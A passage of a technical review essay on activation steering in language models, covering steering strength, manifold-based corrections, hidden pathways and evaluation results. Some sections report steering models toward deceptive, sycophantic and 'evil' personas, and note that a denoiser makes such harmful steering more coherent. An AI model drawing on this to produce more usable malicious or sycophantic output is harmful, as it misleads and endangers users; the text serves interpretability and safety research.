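The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall, and at 0.69 to 0.82 within single models. Agreement, measured as the average cosine similarity between μ and the individual differences, correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82. Part of the ratio's correlation could be an artefact of vector length. Unless the vectors are scaled to equal length, a longer μ raises the ratio and also makes each step of the multiplier larger, which steepens the slope. But agreement ignores length, so length can't be the whole explanation.

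Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known set of overlapping features to find out why separation matters. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the average difference recovered the intended feature's direction. Vectors from well-separated classes may therefore steer better because they are better estimates of that direction. But the simulation assumes that a true direction exists, so it can't be evidence that one does.

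Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested two measures of the activations' shape. Manifold capacity, which measures how easily the two clouds of activations can be told apart after random compression, had correlations of 0.47 to 0.76. The intrinsic dimension of the differences had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.39. Simple statistics were mostly better predictors, which gives some support to adding a vector, although neither shape measure captures curvature. The tests were all multiple choice, so steering could still ruin the text even for a behaviour that looks steerable on them.

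*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) seems to contradict these results. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (r = −0.045) between the size of the difference between positive and negative examples and how strongly the steered text showed the behaviour. But they didn't divide the difference by the spread within each class, and a large gap between two very scattered classes can still give a poor estimate of the direction. They also measured the average level of the behaviour, which depends partly on how readily the model shows it without steering.

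More data won't help if the right direction changes with the context. Robertson and colleagues collected 500 activation differences for each of 20 concepts, such as apathy and a fixation on cooking, by applying five pairs of contrasting prompts to 100 questions. They define a concept's granularity as

G = γ / A

where γ is the average cosine similarity between differences from the same question and A is the average over all pairs of differences. A value near 1 means that the concept has much the same direction for every question, and a higher value means that the direction depends on the question. Concepts with higher granularity took more trials to tune (r = 0.44) and reached lower scores even at the best settings (r = −0.46).

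The weekday circle is an extreme case. Each step from one day to the next points in a different direction, and the seven steps form a closed loop, so they average to zero and an averaged vector for "one day later" would do nothing. Robertson and colleagues accept that concepts with high granularity may need vectors that depend on context, which concedes a point to the manifold view. Still, a correlation of −0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the best scores.

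### Finding the right strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the effects of α in a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. The probability of the target concept follows an S-curve. The damage, measured as the increase in cross-entropy (the average penalty for poor next-token predictions), is approximately

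ΔCE ≈ ½Kα²

when α is small. K is larger when the vector shifts the scores of different tokens by very different amounts. There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. At low strength, doubling the dose therefore roughly doubles the effect and quadruples the damage. This is a good argument for moderation, though the same reasoning applies to any small, smooth edit, including one that follows a curve.

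Taimeskhanov and colleagues also explain what happens at very high strength. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it, so the direction of the activation matters much more than its length. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and 0.4 times as long, the sum points 22° away from the activation. The angle is 45° when the two have equal length and 84° when the added vector is ten times as long. As α grows, the prompt has less influence, until the output depends only on v. In this account, quality falls because the prompt loses influence, whereas Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to distance from the manifold.

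Experiments on eleven language models mostly agreed with the theory. Damage followed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths. With very strong steering towards "evil", words such as "horrifying" and "destruction" were among the most likely next tokens. The concept curves were usually S-shaped, but at some settings punctuation became the most likely output and the text degenerated.

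Someone has to find the usable range of strengths for each vector. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an automatic way to find the upper end of that range, by searching for the largest α at which a grader model still judges the output coherent. The choice among three graders mattered much less than the choice of model to steer.

Robertson and colleagues searched over layers as well, with nine strengths from 0.5 to 4.5. Some concepts worked over a broad range of settings and others only in a narrow one. On average, the search took 13.7 trials to reach 95% of the best score it eventually found. Restricting it to the 15 layers where the activation differences agreed most cut the average to 8.2 trials, but noticeably hurt the result in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. Each trial involves generating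 and judging many responses, so finding a vector can take a lot of compute even though using it takes little.

The best strength can also vary from prompt to prompt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a small model's performance in mathematics by rewriting some of the weights of that model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the rewrite was equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. The rewrite was meant to stop the small model from repeating itself, so here steering made the text more coherent. Astra built the direction from short synthetic examples with and without repetition, which worked substantially better than using the small model's own output.

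### Fluent answers from a poorly aimed vector

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, measured the strength window for sycophancy in detail. Buchan presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. For example, the user thinks cats are better than dogs in one conversation and the reverse in another. A model that agrees both times is probably just agreeing with the user. The steering vector was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement, and Buchan added it at layer 8.

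With a vector like this, α = 1 moves an average agreeing activation to the disagreeing average, and α = 2 moves it twice as far. Validity, roughly the share of replies that count as usable answers, stayed above 88% up to α = 2 and fell below 68% at α = 4. Agreement on the sycophantic topics had already dropped below half by α = 0.5. Validity is a lenient test, because a reply that opens with a clear "no" and then wanders could still count as valid, but the replies also didn't get systematically shorter.

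However, the vector also reduced agreement with true statements. At α = 2, agreement on sycophantic topics fell from about 93% without steering to 9%, while agreement with plainly true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell from about 96% to 72%. At α = 1, the figures were 33% and 78%. The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement lay in largely separate subspaces, but the vector projected equally onto both.

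Coherence scores would not have detected this problem, because most of the wrong answers were usable replies. A defender of additive steering would blame the contrast used to build the vector, which separated agreement from disagreement instead of sycophantic agreement from justified agreement. Buchan leaves open whether a more carefully built vector would pass the same test.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of extracting a vector. They found that largely separate directions control what a model reports about its risk-taking and what it does in a risky task. A vector that changes questionnaire answers may therefore have little effect on the behaviour itself.

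### Fifty behaviours on one model

Bas and Novak's results are harder to reconcile with the case for adding vectors. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score the output from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 when they prompted for the behaviour instead. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models they prompted. How strongly the steered output displayed the target behaviour depended heavily on the type of behaviour, as the table shows.

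| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked worst for public figures, and the quality of those responses also began to fall at low strengths. Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. Among formatting changes, steering could produce double spacing but often failed with capital letters.

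Excessive steering strength probably accounts for part of the poor coherence. The averages include every trial, with coefficients from 1 to 20, and coherence was close to zero at the top of that range. When the vector is the difference between two class averages, α = 20 moves the activation twenty times the distance between them. Archetypes had a poor average but reached some of the highest peak scores at modest strengths. For the vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could also be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed, which suggests that noise in the direction causes some of the loss in quality.

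Bas and Novak used the same layer for every behaviour, which Robertson and colleagues criticise, so a better layer might also help. But steering towards public figures worked badly both on average and at the best strength. Prompting also gave far more coherent text without any search over layers or strengths, which is a serious problem for a method whose main attraction is convenience.

### One vector, four tasks

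Hewitt challenges the assumption behind tuning α, which is that strength controls how much of one behaviour a vector produces. In one experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a single vector that steers a language model towards four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, at four strengths. Each strength produced only its own task. In another experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

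This is possible because the layers of a network aren't linear. Many networks contain units that stay at zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in proportion to it, which is the function r(x) = max(x, 0). Three such units are enough to create an effect that appears only around one strength:

r(α − 1) − 2r(α − 2) + r(α − 3)

This expression is 0 up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, and is 0 again from α = 3 onwards. A real model has many thousands of units, so gradient descent has many ways to find a direction along which different groups of them respond at different strengths.

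Hewitt's four strengths don't just produce more or less of the same behaviour, so testing a vector at one strength doesn't establish what it will do at another. A sweep that scores only the intended behaviour could also miss other behaviours that appear. The experiment with sums raises the same concern about combining vectors, such as one for truthfulness and one for refusal.

But Hewitt optimized the vectors to do this. A contrastive vector comes from averaging activations, not from searching for unusual effects, so there is less reason to expect it to produce a second task at higher strength. Optimization can find strange vectors. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a forum post about a small model with 2,048-dimensional activations, reports hundreds of perpendicular vectors that all make the model write code, and they can't all be its one direction for code. The smooth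 curves in *Time in the Residual Stream* and the mostly S-shaped ones that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found also suggest that raising the strength often gradually increases the same effect. Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear but objects to relying on that.

Hewitt also sees no reason to regard contrastive vectors as more natural, because an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object too. Braun's results partly support this. Seven styles of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so the contrastive method doesn't pick out a unique direction either. Hewitt adds that vectors learned by gradient descent steer better while preserving quality. Defenders of additive steering therefore can't easily recommend looking for the best direction and then dismiss the method that finds it.

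Hewitt invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" formally. One possible definition is closeness to the activations of ordinary inputs, but defenders of plain vectors would then have to measure distance from the manifold after all. A more direct test would be to raise the strength of ordinary contrastive vectors step by step and have a judge look for unintended behaviours.

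## The case that distance from the manifold is the wrong test

On the third view of steering, we should check what the later layers do with an edited activation. The activation's distance from natural ones is a poor guide to this, even when measured exactly.

Suppose ordinary inputs produce only two activations, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A later unit computes r(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where r is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into 0. Nothing downstream depends on x₃. Both natural activations have x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the unit is always off. Moving (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), a distance of 1, switches the unit on. Moving (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 5), a distance of 5, has no effect downstream. A distance limit strict enough to block the first edit also blocks the second, and a looser limit, such as 3, blocks only the harmless second edit.

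Better statistics don't fix this, because the natural activations vary in neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₃. Nothing computed from them can show that x₁ + x₂ matters and x₃ doesn't, since that depends on the network's weights. A pullback metric takes the weights into account, but near (0, 1, 0) the unit is off and its output has zero slope in every direction, so the metric doesn't distinguish x₁ + x₂ from x₃ either.

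### The dispute over learned directions

The problem first came up in interpretability research, where people edit activations to find out how a model works. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes to match. A finer version copies only the component along one direction, and distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces the desired change. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along such a direction can produce the change by activating a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

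Their toy network turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is 0 for every x, so only h₃ carries the signal. They call h₂ dormant because it would change the output if it were not 0. Suppose x is 1 in one run and 5 in another. Copying h₃ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Copying the component along (1, 1, 0) instead gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 5, but the change comes entirely through the dormant h₂.

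Distance from the manifold ranks the two edits in the wrong order. Natural activations lie on the line (t, 0, t). The edit that uses h₃ lands 2.83 from this line, farther than the edit that uses the dormant coordinate, which lands 2.45 from it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete a sentence that introduces two people, say Mary and John, and stops just before naming the person John gives something to. The right answer is "Mary". They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each edit removed. Editing along a direction that DAS learned inside one layer removed 46.7% of the preference, while copying the entire activation at the same place strengthened it by 8%. When they dropped the part of the learned direction that the rest of the network ignores, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

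In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information, and would treat a well-supported case in a real model as evidence of latent causal structure. They also object to the test of dropping the ignored part. They calculate that in the toy network even h₃, which both sides consider genuine, keeps only 20% of its effect under this test.

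That figure depends on leaving the remainder of the direction at its reduced length. Scaling it back to length 1 restores the full effect, but does the same for the suspect direction, because both remainders point along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40%, more than the genuine one. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails on this example, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that a change of coordinates swaps the roles of the directions in the toy network.

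The two groups also read the GPT-2 result differently. The learned direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting the log-odds by almost half is a large effect for a single component, since a few such components would flip the answer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later became a co-author of the original paper's conference version. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. They also think edits to the residual stream, the usual site of steering, are less prone to it.

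### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues extended the argument from learned directions to interventions in general. They call an edit divergent if it lands outside the natural activations of the class it aims at, which is hard to avoid. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes contain every point made by mixing coordinates in this way. Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods on Llama-based models: adding a difference of means, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. In all three, the edited activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. The methods still often produced the expected behaviour, so an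 edit can diverge and still work.

Some divergence is harmless because the later computation ψ ignores it. The paper defines the behavioural null-space as

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

where X is a set of activations. In the three-coordinate example, (0, 0, 5) belongs to this set. But an edit can be harmless for one purpose and not for another. Someone who only wants a different output may not care which units produce it, while someone who wants to learn how the model normally produces that output does.

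Pernicious divergence switches on a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues show that an ordinary steering vector can do this. Their network reads four numbers into three units:

- u₁ = r(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = r(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = r(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

It answers "A" if the three add up to more than 0. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table gives each unit's value before and after adding v to the class B activations.

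| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B activation plus v: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second B activation plus v: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Adding v changes the answer to "A" for both activations. For the first, it works through u₃, which no natural input activates, and for the second, through u₁, which class A inputs also use. But both edited activations are exactly 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so no threshold on that distance could separate them.

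A hidden pathway can also cause what Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change, one that appears only in some contexts. They extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal c. On natural activations the score for C is c − 1, which is negative until c passes 1. With u₃ switched on at 0.5, the score becomes c − 0.5. The edited network still outputs "A" while c is below 0.75, but outputs "C" above that. Someone who tested the steering vector only at low c would miss the change. Ruling out such changes would mean testing every context, which isn't feasible.

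### Pulling edits back towards natural activations

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by penalizing it while learning the edit. They average natural activations that already have the properties the edit should produce, and penalize edits that land far from that average. On a seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence of DAS edits without reducing their success rate. On artificial data, training on the penalty alone cut the Earth Mover's Distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with success above 99% in both cases.

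Directions learned with the penalty also transferred better to classes they had not been trained on. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in success on these new classes. This is the paper's best evidence that distance is informative, but it comes from a small artificial task, and the runs used different training objectives, which could affect transfer independently of divergence.

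### Testing what happens downstream

Nobody knows which successful edits to a real model depend on hidden pathways, so it is hard to check whether distance detects them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* gets around this by planting the pathways. The experiments used four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, and two tasks: choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she". Each planted unit computes

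a = r(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any test prompt. The unit therefore stays at 0 on all of those prompts, and the model's answers to them don't change. An edit can push u·x past b, though. The researchers then switch the planted units off and rerun the edited model. If a successful edit stops working, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

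They applied about 1.4 million edits, including difference-of-means vectors at up to five times their normal strength. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. Distance to the nearest natural activation and distance from a locally fitted surface scored between 0.20 and 0.62. On the pronoun task, both scored below 0.5 for every model, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. They suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the answer, while a genuine change often takes a larger edit. Mahalanobis distance scored inconsistently, from 0.28 to 0.82.

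Distance does better when the comparison includes failed edits as well as successful ones. Nearest-neighbour distance then scored 0.53 to 0.84 at identifying edits whose output depended mostly on the planted units. A large distance is therefore some reason to suspect that an edit relies on those units, though a small distance is no evidence against this when the edit works.

Hidden-Pathway Contribution, the proposed alternative, records the range of values that each neuron in the later layers takes on ordinary prompts with the same answer. It then reruns the edited model with each of these neurons held inside its range, and divides the resulting drop in preference for the answer by the model's normal preference. For example, if the model normally prefers the answer by 4 units of log-odds, the edited model prefers it by 3, and holding the neurons in range reduces that to 1, the score is (3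 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. That is partly by design, since holding neurons in range nearly switches the planted units off. In a harder version, where every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual, the test scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Projecting the later activations onto a surface fitted to nearby natural ones raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of those cases, but the score for Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task stayed at chance. The manifold therefore does help with the hardest cases when applied to the layers that respond to the edit.

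In unmodified models, at most 0.2% of successful difference-of-means edits depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, which is reassuring for ordinary steering vectors. The main exception was DAS on Qwen2.5-7B. When it couldn't use the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement depended on out-of-range neurons. But this check for out-of-range neurons caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept every neuron in range, so it can't rule out hidden pathways of that kind in unmodified models.

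### Pathways through attention

Hidden-Pathway Contribution also leaves out attention, which moves information between tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found many unusual effects in attention. They compared copying a whole activation with copying only its component along a direction learned by DAS. The model produced the whole activation itself, so the effect of copying it is a natural reference point.

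Across six small unmodified models, the single direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of task, layer and part of the sentence tested. At 4,300 of them, the direction changed the output even though the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small; the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. Holding the attention pattern fixed removed three quarters of their total.

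The size of an edit can't be used to detect this, because copying one component never moves the activation further than copying all of it. The way the direction was chosen matters more. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used a plain difference of means as the direction, copying that component had 0.88 times the total effect of copying the whole activation, excluding one type of task. This is encouraging for standard steering vectors, although the experiments copied components between runs and did not add multiples of a vector. The experiments also raise the worry, still untested, that an edit trained to remove an unsafe behaviour might suppress it through a different route and leave the model's usual route to it intact.

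### What staying on the manifold guarantees

Supporters of manifold steering can fairly reply that if an edit replaces a layer's activations with ones that some ordinary input produces, the later layers do exactly what they would do on that input. No hidden pathway can switch on, even if nobody knows where the pathways are. Staying on the manifold is therefore sufficient to avoid them, although the edit to (0, 1, 5) shows that it isn't necessary. A downstream test can't guarantee this because it covers only the units and contexts that someone thought to check.

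*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* provides some experimental support for this too. It reports that penalizing unnatural activations in the later layers of GPT-2 cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5% on the pronoun task. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. However, when the researchers barred DAS from using the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes came through planted pathways despite the penalty.

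The guarantee also requires the fitted manifold to be accurate. In the three-coordinate example, every point on the straight line between the two natural activations has x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the unit stays off along the whole line. But a deeper network could contain a unit that computes r(0.5 − |x₁ − x₂|), which is off at both natural activations and on at their midpoint. A surface that fills the gaps between observed activations can therefore pass through points that switch on a hidden pathway.

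The guarantee also doesn't carry over to an edit at a single token. The edited activation may be natural for one prompt while the surrounding tokens still carry activations from another, and the later layers may never have received that combination. This may be a minor problem in practice. When *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tested copying a whole natural activation at one token in unmodified models, none of the successful edits depended heavily on out-of-range neurons.

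Staying on the manifold can also block edits that work through ordinary units. In the network with units u₁ to u₃, Grant and colleagues projected the edit that used u₃ onto the line between the two class A activations. This switched u₃ off, and the answer was no longer "A". The edit that used the ordinary unit u₁ also fails, because it projects to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). That point is the average of the two class A activations, but the network doesn't classify it as A. Anyone using a method that fits a curve through averages, such as manifold steering, therefore needs to check that the model treats those averages as it treats real activations.

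## Whether leaving the manifold is what breaks coherence

Strong steering might ruin text because it takes activations off the manifold or just because it changes them a lot. Researchers can test this by pushing an activation with a vector, moving it back towards natural activations, and checking whether fluency returns while the steering effect stays the same. Luo and colleagues ran this experiment in February 2026 using their Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a denoising network they had trained on a billion activations.

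### Repairing an activation with noise

GLP is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Luo and colleagues took its training activations from the middle layer of a Llama model reading web text, and scaled each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1. In training, they mixed each activation z₀ with random noise ε:

zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

Here t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The network sees zₜ and t and has to predict ε − z₀, which is how the mixture changes as t increases. Following that prediction backwards in small steps removes the noise. Starting from pure noise, this produces a new activation. To repair a steered activation, the method starts halfway:

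1. Add the steering vector to the activation, as usual.
2. Mix the scaled result half and half with noise (t = 0.5).
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps, undo the scaling and pass the result to the next layer.

Suppose an activation has two normally distributed coordinates that are nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.99. Natural activations vary widely along the line where the coordinates match (a standard deviation of 1.41) and very little across it (0.1). A perfect denoiser that starts at t = 0.5 multiplies both the steering edit and the added noise by s/√(s² + 1), where s is the standard deviation in that direction. This shrinks a push of 3 units to 2.45 along the line and to 0.30 across it. The correction therefore mostly removes movement in directions where natural activations barely vary, and it removes most of the steering effect if that effect depends on such a direction.

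The repair makes the model's predictions worse even when nobody has steered the activation. When Luo and colleagues noised and denoised ordinary activations and put them back into Llama 3.1 8B, the model's loss rose by 0.051, which is about a 5% increase in perplexity. Activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder raised the loss by 0.198, or about 22% in perplexity. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, which neither the denoiser nor the autoencoder had trained on, the loss rose by 0.086 and 0.222 respectively.

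GLP also had lower (better) Fréchet distances than the autoencoder, even though it generated its activations from pure noise while the autoencoder started from real ones. The distances were 0.53 for GLP and 1.99 for the autoencoder on the one-billion-parameter Llama, and 5.93 and 6.91 on the eight-billion-parameter one.

### Fluency at the same steering effect

Luo and colleagues tested the correction on 500 random sparse-autoencoder features, persona vectors for traits such as sycophancy, and a difference-of-means vector for positive sentiment. They varied the steering strength and compared the best combinations of concept and fluency scores each method reached. The correction improved the trade-off in all three cases.

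Strong steering often produces repetitive text, but this was less common with the correction in the paper's examples. When steered towards positive sentiment and given the opening "as a young child," the uncorrected model kept repeating "I was a very good student." With the correction, it wrote about being fascinated by the story of a little girl, even though the vector was a third stronger (1.6 times the typical activation length instead of 1.2).

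This comparison shows that the size of the edit can't be the whole reason steered text loses coherence. If the correction only weakened the vector, or only gave the prompt more influence relative to it, it would have had the same effect as a smaller α and left the trade-off unchanged.

It is harder to show that closeness to the manifold caused the improvement. The correction leaves some random variation in each activation, which might reduce repetition on its own, much as more random sampling does. Luo and colleagues didn't report a control that adds the noise without a trained denoiser. But they trained GLPs of several sizes on the smaller Llama, and steering with those that had more training compute scored higher on both concept and fluency. All the GLPs used the same amount of noise, so noise alone doesn't explain the differences. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that learning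 the distribution of activations matters, although a better denoiser also does less damage of its own.

Alternatively, the correction may work by improving a mediocre vector. In the two-coordinate example, it multiplies the vector by the same factors wherever the activation starts, so applying those factors once and then steering in the ordinary way would give the same result. If the real correction behaves similarly, defenders of additive steering could reasonably cite the result as support for their method. An experiment could test this by averaging the GLP-corrected vector over many prompts and then adding that average without GLP.

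The correction helped most when the added vector was at least as long as the activation, as the manifold view predicts. This also makes the experiment less informative about moderate strengths, where there is less damage to repair.

Fluent text can also be useless. In one example, the prompt asked for the solution of x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, and the steered feature represented proper nouns and dates. The uncorrected model listed pairs of numbers as if for a multiple-choice test. The corrected model wrote a fluent but invented history of the equation, in which a researcher publishes a result in 1983. Neither gave the real solution, which is 4. The correction restored the grammar but didn't return the model to the task, so the gains in fluency don't amount to full coherence.

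*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) follows the same steering protocol but describes drift off the manifold as only a possible cause of lost fluency. Its transformer passes activations through a sparse code, and later layers keep only the largest entries, which could discard stray components of an edit. It reached a higher peak concept score than an ordinary transformer (about 0.23 against 0.18) and lost fluency more slowly as steering strength rose. But the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

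### A stronger "evil" persona

One of the persona vectors makes the model act "evil". On the instruction-tuned Llama, answers scored 34 out of 100 for fluency with both the uncorrected vector at α = 2 and the corrected one at α = 3, but the answers with the corrected vector were much more malicious. When asked about privacy in the digital age, the model with the corrected vector described itself as "watching and listening to the screams of despair", while with the uncorrected vector it gave a muddled sentence about supreme knowledge and destroying machines. Correction also strengthened the sycophantic and hallucinating personas at equal fluency.

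GLP repairs an activation the same way regardless of what the steering vector represents, so better coherence makes harmful steering more effective too. Garbled output from strong steering gives some crude protection against misuse, and a method that prevents the garbling removes that protection. Luo and colleagues consider the safety risks minimal because GLP can only generate activations, not harmful text or images. Their persona result is a reason to doubt this, since someone who already controls a model's activations could use GLP to get more usable harmful text from the model.

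They name three technical limitations. GLP treats each token's activation separately, so it can't detect whether an activation fits with the ones around it. It also takes only the noised activation as input, and adding the clean one might preserve more information. Finally, most of the work covers the residual stream at a single layer.

### A formula for validity decay

Xu and colleagues approached the same question by deriving what the response to steering should look like if leaving the manifold is what does the damage. Their formula describes "validity", the decoding reliability that they assume falls with distance from the manifold. At steering strength m, they write its average as

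D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the straight line of steering meets the manifold, L sets how slowly validity declines, and p controls how quickly it falls off at large distances. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three. The model's log-odds of preferring the target concept, and of doing the task at all, are then

preference = (am + b)D(m) + c

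utility = b′D(m) + c′

Steering raises preference through the term am but weakens both preference and utility through D. Utility has no am term because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering direction doesn't affect utility directly. The table's example uses m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1. The other values are a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0 for preference, and b′ = 4 and c′ = −2 for utility.

| Strength m | Validity D | Probability of preferring the concept | Probability of doing the task |
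|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 27% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 50% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 62% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 65% | 23% |
| 8 | 0.06 | 60% | 15% |

Preference at first rises almost in proportion to steering strength, then levels off and falls slightly, while utility only declines. Beyond a strength of about 4, more steering makes both worse.

Curves of this form fit the data closely. On two models and three datasets, R² was between 0.83 and 0.99 for preference and between 0.96 and 0.99 for utility. The data included both steering vectors and small changes to the weights, so the pattern isn't limited to editing activations.

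But a good fit is weak evidence for the explanation. Xu and colleagues never measured the distance between an activation and the manifold. They fitted m₀, L and p to the same outputs that the formula is meant to explain, and the utility curve has eight adjustable parameters to describe roughly a single peak. When they fitted the curves on one set of questions and applied them to another, the utility curves for steering vectors mostly held up, with an R² of at least 0.96 in all but one case (0.37). The preference curves transferred less reliably, with R² from −0.14 to 0.99. These results show that the shape is often stable, but not what produces it.

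Other theories also predict this shape. Near m = 0, with m₀ = 0, the formula reduces to a loss of utility proportional to m². Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the same quadratic loss without mentioning a manifold. Separating the two accounts would require comparing edits of equal size that lie at different distances from natural activations.

The data also don't fit well with the idea that M is the set of natural activations. In some cases, steering slightly in one direction increased utility, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the "utility manifold". But an unsteered activation is natural by definition. If a small edit can bring it closer to the manifold, then "manifold" here means the region where the model performs best, and the claim that performance falls as activations leave it is nearly circular.

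Their practical method, SPLIT, doesn't measure distance either. It trains the intervention to minimize

λₚℒₚ + λₙℒₙ + γ·max(0, θ − (ℒₙ − ℒₚ))

where ℒₚ and ℒₙ are the model's losses on an answer that shows the concept and on a matched answer that shows its opposite. The first two terms keep both answers likely, which preserves the ability to do the task, and the last one rewards a gap of at least θ in favour of the concept. On Gemma 2 9B, vectors trained this way scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency. The best competing vectors scored 1.56, and a plain difference of means scored 1.06. On Qwen2.5 7B, the lead over the best competitor was only 0.01. Although the manifold model inspired it, the method amounts to choosing a better vector and adding it in the usual way.

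### Steering three attention heads

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for lost coherence. The residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, so a steering vector taken from it includes noise unrelated to the target behaviour. Strong steering amplifies this noise along with the behaviour. On this account, the remedy is to steer the component where the behaviour arises.

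Izawa and colleagues looked for that component in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. In both models, the persona direction changed sharply at one attention layer and then stayed stable. Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, and just three heads in that layer accounted for most of the change. Steering only those three produced the personas with much less loss of coherence than steering the whole residual stream.

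An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, each multiplied by a fixed matrix. Adding a constant vector to three heads therefore adds a constant vector to the residual stream at that point, restricted to directions those heads can write to. This is still additive steering, with a more selective vector and no correction towards the manifold. The narrower edit may also stay closer to natural activations, but Izawa and colleagues didn't measure that.

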